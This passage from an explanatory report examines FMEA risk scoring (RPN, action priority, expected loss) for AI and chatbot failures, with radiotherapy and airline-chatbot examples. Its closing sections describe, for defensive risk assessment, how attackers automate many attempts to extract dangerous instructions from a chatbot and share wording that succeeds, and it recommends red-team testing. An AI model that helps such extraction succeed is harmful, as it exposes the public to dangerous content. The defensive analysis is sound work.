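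Action priority also leaves many risks tied, because it has only three levels. Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment*, applied the method to a laser-cutting process and rated 67% of its risks Low, 29% Medium and 4% High. After a round of improvements, every risk was Low, so the action priorities could no longer help the factory choose what to improve next.

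#### Severity first

Wheeler replaces the risk priority number with a three-digit code that requires no arithmetic. The team rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5 and writes the ratings side by side in that order. Sorting the 125 possible codes from high to low puts the most severe failures at the top, and occurrence matters only between failures of equal severity.

If each pair of ratings on the ten-point scale becomes one level, modes A and C are both 513 and B is 233. Mode C therefore gets attention, and no change of occurrence table can move B above it. But the same rule ranks a 511 above a 455. The 511 could be a severe failure that happens once in a trillion queries and is almost always detected, while the 455 could be only one severity level lower, happen in half of all answers and be impossible to detect. One of Wheeler's readers raised this problem by asking whether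 799 or 811 is the higher risk. Because error probabilities cover so many powers of ten, a team that ranks strictly by severity first could work on failures that hardly ever happen while common ones continue.

Franceschini and Galetto also use only operations that an ordinal scale permits, but they let the team choose how much each rating matters. When all three matter equally, the risk code is the lowest of the three ratings. Mode A then gets a 2, B a 4 and C a 1, so the severe failures come last. With the importance levels from their example, which are full for severity, medium for occurrence and lowest for detection, A and C get a 6 and B stays at 4. The ranking still depends on how much the team decides severity should count, even without multiplication.

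#### A criticality matrix

The IEC's 2018 standard also added a method based on a criticality matrix, which is a risk matrix for failure modes. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* gives an example with five-point scales. Ratings of 4 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 3 for detection give an RPN of 36, which is "undesirable" in the accompanying cut-off table. The same item is "unacceptable" in a matrix that uses only severity and occurrence.

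For mode C, the company can decide what the matrix cell for severity 10 and occurrence 1 requires, such as a senior review. But one in a million and one in a billion still fall in the same cell, and matrices have the ranking problems that Cox described. Braband's railway matrix addresses the first problem by using actual rates and setting a tolerable rate for each severity class. A technical failure that could directly kill several people may happen no more than once in a billion operating hours, and one that would typically kill one person no more than once in 100 million. A developer could set similar limits for its failures, per query or per day, and compare the measured *p* with the limit without ranking anything.

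#### Expected loss

A team with a measured *p* can skip the ratings and calculate the expected loss. Flaig (2015), in *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, proposes multiplying the cost of a failure by its probability and dividing by 11 − D. Cost and probability are both on ratio scales, so their product is meaningful. But D, the detection rating, is ordinal, so dividing by 11 − D again treats an ordinal rating as a quantity. The airline reads 1 conversation in 100 and has a detection rating of 8, so Flaig's formula divides its loss by 3, which implies that this reading prevents two thirds of the damage.

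It is better to use the escape probability *q* itself. Suppose that the airline's chatbot invents a policy in 1 refund answer in 2,000, that 1 customer in 10 who reads the policy buys a ticket because of it, and that each such case costs C$812, as the tribunal ordered in Moffatt's. If staff catch 1% of the errors in time, the expected loss over a million refund questions is:

1,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.1 × 0.99 × C$812 ≈ C$40,000

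This shows how much a repair helps, which neither the RPN nor the sum can do. Cutting *p* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 prevents 9,000 errors in a million answers, while cutting it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 prevents 90. On the half-decade scale, each improvement lowers the airline's RPN by 96 points and the sum by 2.

Mode C is harder to price. Suppose that 1 dangerous answer in 10,000 leads to a serious injury, that no dangerous answers are caught, and that the developer values the injury at $10 million. The expected loss is then a tenth of a cent per query, or $1 million a day at a billion queries. If the injury rate and the dollar value are each off by a factor of ten, the estimate could be 100 times too high or too low. The calculation at least shows which figures are uncertain, whereas a severity rating of 10 hides this.

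Some people will also object to putting a price on injury. A reader of Flaig's article doubted that the method would work for personal safety, and another replied that safety failures should get a severity of 10 and require action whatever their other ratings, with the cost calculation used for the rest. There is a case for counting one large disaster as worse than many small losses with the same total, and Braband's railway matrix allows slightly for this. Carnegie Mellon University's slides *Risk Priority Number* (2014) mention a weighted sum as an option. On logarithmic scales, giving severity twice the weight would count a tenfold increase in cost as a hundredfold one, which is a very strong allowance.

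### Starting a discussion or deciding what gets done

Many practitioners accept that the RPN is poor arithmetic and use it anyway. One reader told Wheeler that people argue too much over scores and too little over whether the worksheet defines its failure modes, causes and controls properly. Another called the RPN an aid to engineering judgment, not a substitute for it. Wheeler still held that the numbers had contributed nothing to the success of teams that used RPNs.

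The practitioners have a point about short worksheets. If a team discusses all twenty rows, the order hardly matters, and arguing about why a row has a 6 may reveal a missing control. But Barsalou notes that an FMEA can have hundreds of rows, and that teams start with the highest RPNs and stop when they run out of time or money, so they may never discuss the failures with the lowest RPNs.

The defence fails altogether when an RPN above a fixed value triggers action. Experts advise against such thresholds, but Barsalou reports that some customers impose them. These are three possible rules. The first uses the threshold of 100 from Barsalou's study, the second is one team's rule for its top priority, as described by iSixSigma, and the third is an example policy from Franceschini and Galetto:

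| Rule for action | A, half-decade | A, one-in-N | A, per-thousand | C, half-decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPN of 100 or more | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Severity of 7 or more and RPN of 150 or more | No | Yes | No | No |
| Severity above 9, or RPN above 500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the first two rules, the choice of occurrence table determines whether anyone has to act on a dangerous answer. Mode C triggers neither rule on the half-decade scale. Even if its detection rating rose to 10, its RPN would be only 100, the maximum for any row with an occurrence rating of 1. The third rule flags A and C every time because it tests severity separately.

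Barsalou compared an RPN threshold of 100 with the action priority table on 10,000 simulated rows, with ratings spread evenly from 1 to 10. About 8% of the rows with a High priority had an RPN below 100, and 13% of those with a Low priority had an RPN of 100 or more. In total, 5,141 rows met the threshold, while 3,199 had a High priority and about 5,300 had a High or Medium priority. Ratings in real worksheets are less evenly spread, so the proportions would differ, but a team that followed the threshold would miss some severe failures while working on trivial ones.

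A chatbot team should therefore review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, however rare, and compare its *p* with a limit set in advance. The team can rank the other failures by expected loss, or by the sum of logarithmic ratings if it knows the loss from each failure only roughly. If a customer requires an RPN, the team can calculate one from the customer's occurrence table for the customer's worksheet, without using it to make its own decisions.

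## How have published analyses of machine-learning systems set the occurrence rating?

Most published analyses have set the occurrence rating (O) by expert judgment. Of five that apply FMEA, or something close to it, to a machine-learning system, only one gives the range of probabilities behind its ratings, and its authors chose the ratings without measuring anything. Three others give no probabilities for O, and the abstract of the fifth mentions none.

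*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) rates a model that helps physicians read scans. *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, a 2025 conference poster by Faught, Klages and colleagues, considers a language model that advises a hospital's physicists on policies and guidelines. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) assesses hospital discharge summaries written by a language model. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of an AI agent system that does audit work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts FMEA to AI systems in general.

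| Analysis | Occurrence scale | Unit | Basis of O | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercolli and colleagues | 1 to 10, in percentages | Not stated | The authors' judgment | More checks on the model and on how physicians use its output |
| Faught and colleagues | Scores with no stated probabilities | Not stated | Six physicists' judgment, averaged | 14 of 22 failure modes marked for attention |
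| Bednarczyk and colleagues | Five ordinal levels | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | A rating method with 14 failure modes |
| Boston and colleagues | "Probability", without numerical levels | Not stated for the rating | No numerical rating | 243 findings sent to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking |
| Pan and colleagues | None | Miles, task-hours or tool calls suggested for exposure | None | A list of controls for each failure mode |

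### What the language-model analyses did

Faught and colleagues had six medical physicists list the ways their adviser could fail, then independently score every item on the combined list. The list had 22 failure modes, half of them listed by only one physicist each. The only mode all six listed was that the model might not cope well with updated policies. Fourteen modes had an RPN of at least 125, the level at which radiotherapy guidance suggests more attention.

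The physicists also asked a language model to do its own FMEA. It produced ten failure modes, six of which overlapped with theirs. The root-mean-square difference between the RPNs for those six was 66, but both methods put each mode on the same side of 125. This comparison measures agreement between two sets of judgments, and the abstract doesn't report how many wrong answers the adviser gave. The team could easily test this. If the adviser answered 300 representative policy questions without an error, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%.

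Bednarczyk and colleagues had reviewers annotate 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, had written from the records of four patients in Geneva. The abstract reports how well the reviewers agreed on failure modes, severity and detectability, but not on occurrence. That may be because occurrence can be counted rather than judged once reviewers agree on which summaries contain a failure.

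But 36 summaries are too few to support a rating. If a failure appeared in none of them, its true rate could still be as high as 8%, so every rating on the half-decade scale would remain possible. The uncertainty is even greater because the summaries came from only four patients and are unlikely to be independent.

Boston and colleagues had much more data. They monitored 220 runs of their agent system on invented sets of audit documents, some with errors deliberately added. Their triage method replaces O and D with probability and exposure, but it routes findings by severity alone. People investigate findings that could make the audit materially wrong, while software tracks those that leave the result degraded but usable. This routing cut the number of findings for people to read by a factor of 43.

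One defect, a gap in how the system's parts fitted together, appeared in every run. Its O is 10 on any scale, which fits the argument by Carlson's reader that software always repeats the same bug. The monitors could not distinguish clean documents from those with errors the researchers had added, so dividing the number of alarms by the number of runs would have given the wrong *p* for those errors. Boston and colleagues conclude that such a system needs its structural faults repaired before anyone can usefully monitor individual errors, and the same seems true of rating their occurrence.

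Pan and colleagues' worksheet lists causes, warning signs and controls for 12 failure modes, including hallucination, unsafe actions and poisoned memory, but gives no ratings. They cite the Air Canada case among their examples and explain that a rating is often impossible because incident reports usually lack a denominator. They would like public registries to record how many users, task-hours or tool calls a system has.

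One published analysis covers 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by the number of events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. The events also varied more than a simple model of independent events allows. For Waymo, accounting for this raised the standard error of the monthly trend from 0.011 to 0.016, and an apparent improvement of about 2% a month was no longer distinguishable from no change. A team that rates a chatbot from its incident log could likewise count incidents without dividing by usage and underestimate the uncertainty in a trend.

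### The radiotherapy scale

Mercolli and colleagues take their scale from the radiotherapy report of Task Group 100 (TG-100) of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Their example is a general imaging workflow in which a scanner produces an image of a cancer patient, a model marks possible tumours, and a physician interprets the result and chooses the treatment.

The TG-100 occurrence scale runs from 0.01% to 5%. *Determining the quality control frequency of an MR‐linac using risk matrix (RM)*, a study of a radiotherapy machine with a built-in MRI scanner, lists all ten levels. The last column converts them to the half-decade scale:

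| TG-100 rating | Failure rate | Half-decade rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 5% | 10 |
| 9 | Above 2%, up to 5% | 9 or 10 |
| 8 | Above 1%, up to 2% | 9 |
| 7 | Above 0.5%, up to 1% | 8 |
| 6 | Above 0.2%, up to 0.5% | 7 or 8 |
| 5 | Above 0.1%, up to 0.2% | 7 |
| 4 | Above 0.05%, up to 0.1% | 6 |
| 3 | Above 0.02%, up to 0.05% | 5 or 6 |
| 2 | Above 0.01%, up to 0.02% | 5 |
| 1 | 0.01% or less | 1 to 4 |

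A model with a 3% error rate gets a 9, while models with error rates of 6% and 50% both get a 10. Any error rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower gets a 1. This is reasonable for a clinic that plans 2,000 treatments a year, where such a failure would happen once in five years, but a chatbot with a million queries a day could fail 100 times a day and still get a 1.

Mercolli and colleagues rate the cause "non-robust model" 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, for an RPN of 240, the highest in the worksheet. They reason that nobody is likely to attack the model with specially altered images, and that ordinary variation between scans won't affect it much. On the TG-100 scale, an occurrence rating of 3 means a probability between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000. They present no test results to support this range and warn readers not to use their ratings in a real FMEA.

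They had tested a model, but for a different purpose. To show how altered images can fool a model, they trained one to outline livers in CT scans. On the test set, its outlines had an average overlap score of 0.857 out of 1 with the correct ones. This score measures quality, and converting it into an occurrence rating requires first deciding how poor an outline has to be to count as a failure.

Some of their ratings are also hard to reconcile. The worksheet gives three causes of a faulty model prediction O ratings of 1, 2 and 3, which add up to at most 0.08% by the TG-100 percentages. A later row, in which faulty model output misleads the physician, has an O of 6, which means more than 0.2%. Adding the failures in data transfer raises the first total only to 0.19%. The example is only an illustration, so the mismatch does little harm, but a column for *p* would have made it obvious.

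Mercolli and colleagues say that subjective ratings can vary widely and make the RPN "a rather uncertain figure of merit", and they question whether multiplying the ratings is meaningful. They still use the ranking to direct quality checks to the model's lack of robustness and to the physician's interpretation and decision. They also suggest that clinics regularly test the model with their own cases, including corrupted and deliberately misleading images. A clinic could base O on the error rate measured in such a test if it counted the ordinary cases separately, since the misleading images would make the error rate far higher than in normal use.

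Other radiotherapy teams have reached similar conclusions. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* calls FMEA "by nature subjective" and therefore recommends continuous monitoring. It concerns the Radiation Planning Assistant, which now outlines organs with deep learning. It is not one of the five analyses above because the FMEA had not yet covered automatic outlining. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 457 high-risk failure modes with published values for O, S or D. The scales and scoring methods varied so much between studies that the reviewers advise against using the values in any analysis.

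### A measured rate in the same worksheet

The poster by Faught and colleagues gives no ratings for individual failure modes, so Mercolli and colleagues' worksheet is better suited to trying out a measured rate. Suppose the clinic replaces its model with a language model that is wrong 6.2% of the time. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports this rate of inaccurate or clinically significant errors for GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, when it answered questions about diagnostic confidence. That task differs from the clinic's, so the figure only illustrates the calculation.

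On the half-decade scale, 12 + 2 log10 0.062 ≈ 9.6, which rounds up to 10. The TG-100 rating is also 10. These are the four rows with the highest RPNs, with S and D unchanged:

| Cause | Published O and RPN | RPN with 6.2%, TG-100 scale | RPN with 6.2%, half-decade scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust model | 3; 240 | 800 | 800 |
| Faulty model output misleads the physician | 6; 120 | 200 | 200 |
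| Human error in interpretation | 3; 120 | 120 | 200 or 240 |
| Insufficient decision support | 3; 120 | 120 | 200 or 240 |

The non-robust model already ranked first and exceeded the threshold of 125, so its priority does not change even though its assumed failure rate rises more than a hundredfold. The measurement matters more for the second row, faulty output, which rises on the TG-100 scale from a three-way tie to second place and crosses the threshold. On the half-decade scale it also crosses the threshold, but so do the two human causes, which then rank level with or above it.

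The threshold of 125 comes from the old scale. With the same S and D, the non-robust model would fall below it only with an O of 1. On the TG-100 scale, that requires a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower, which about 30,000 answers without a failure could support. On the half-decade scale, it requires a rate of 1 in 316,000 or lower, which would need about 950,000 answers without a failure.

### Checking a panel's rating against records

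Radiotherapy also offers a way to test expert ratings. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (Kim, Juneja and Viscariello, 2024) uses records from a clinic where staff check treatment plans twice. The failure studied, an error in the dose calculation, did not involve machine learning, but the method would also work for a chatbot.

Let *N*₁ be the number of failures that the first check catches and *N*₂ the number that the second check catches among those left. If both checks catch the same share *c* of the failures they see, and there are *N* failures in total, then:

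*N*₁ = *cN* and *N*₂ = *c*(*N* − *N*₁)

Solving these gives:

*c* = 1 − *N*₂ ÷ *N*₁ and *N* = *N*₁² ÷ (*N*₁ − *N*₂)

In 2,358 plans, the first check caught 8 errors and the second caught 2. So *c* is 75% and *N* is about 11, which suggests that one error escaped both checks. The failure rate is roughly 0.5%, or an O of 6. A national expert panel had given this failure an average O of 4.4, or about 0.15%, so the clinic's rate was about three times what the experts expected. Kim and colleagues think the panel's rating is probably wrong for their clinic, though their estimate is quite uncertain because it is based on only ten errors.

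In another case, the ratings differed mostly because the failure was defined in two ways. The panel had given inaccurate organ outlines an O of 6, but the clinic's records implied a 10. Staff had recorded every flaw, including those that didn't affect the patient, while the panel had considered only outlines bad enough to cause some harm.

The airline could use the same method by having a second person reread conversations that the first reader had passed, then estimating how many invented policies both readers missed. The second reader must be as likely as the first to catch a failure, including those the first reader overlooked. With two graders built on the same model, *N*₂ would probably be too small, and the team would overestimate the catch rate and underestimate the number of failures.

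### The case for doing without probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that probabilistic risk analysis is impractical for systems built on language models. In its usual form, an analyst lists every bad event *i*, estimates its yearly frequency *f*ᵢ and its consequence *c*ᵢ, and adds up the products:

*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

Gutfraind and Bier object that nobody can list every way that such new and complex systems can fail, that data on how often failures occur are poor, and that attackers adapt to the defences. They propose drawing on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields, most of which can be used without estimating a probability. For example, a designer might put several different filters in series, have the system hand over to a person when something looks wrong, or set decoys for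 intruders. The catalogue includes FMEA as a way of finding failures, and Pan and colleagues' worksheet shows that it can do this without an occurrence column.

The argument is convincing for deliberate misuse. Suppose that 1 query in a million is an attempt to extract dangerous instructions, and that 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In ordinary traffic, *p* is 1 in 10 billion, which gets a 1 on nearly any scale. But an attacker who automates 30,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once and can then share the wording that worked. After that, last month's traffic is a poor basis for estimating *p*, because the attacker is choosing the queries and there is no stable population to average over.

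This argument is weaker for accidents. The airline's customers are not trying to make the chatbot invent a refund policy, and the team can ask it 10,000 refund questions and count the failures. The team also needs a rate to find out whether a strategy works. Gutfraind and Bier cite an earlier study that applied their catalogue to hallucinations in a system that looks up documents. In that study, 15% of the strategies were judged highly promising and new to the project, but this figure counts ideas, not hallucinations prevented. If the airline adds a search step and a second filter, it must measure *p* with and without each one to learn how much each contributes.

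Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that, as data accumulate, estimated frequencies may lead to more cost-effective protection, and that overlapping safeguards add cost and can create new kinds of failure. In May 2025 they considered such data rarely available for AI. The data are still rare in some fields. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, a 2026 review, found that only 2 of 11 studies had measured hallucinations or error rates. But OpenAI, or any other company that can test a model on its own chat logs, can now obtain them.

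For misuse, the team can hire testers to attack the chatbot and record how many succeed within, for example, 1,000 attempts each. This measures the chance that a determined attacker will succeed, and the team can use it to check whether a new filter has made attacks harder. It is not an occurrence rating, because it leaves out how many attackers there will be and how much they will improve. For a severe failure that someone might cause on purpose, the team should write "deliberate; not rated" in the O column and choose safeguards by severity. If the worksheet requires a number, a 10 is safer than a rating taken from ordinary traffic.
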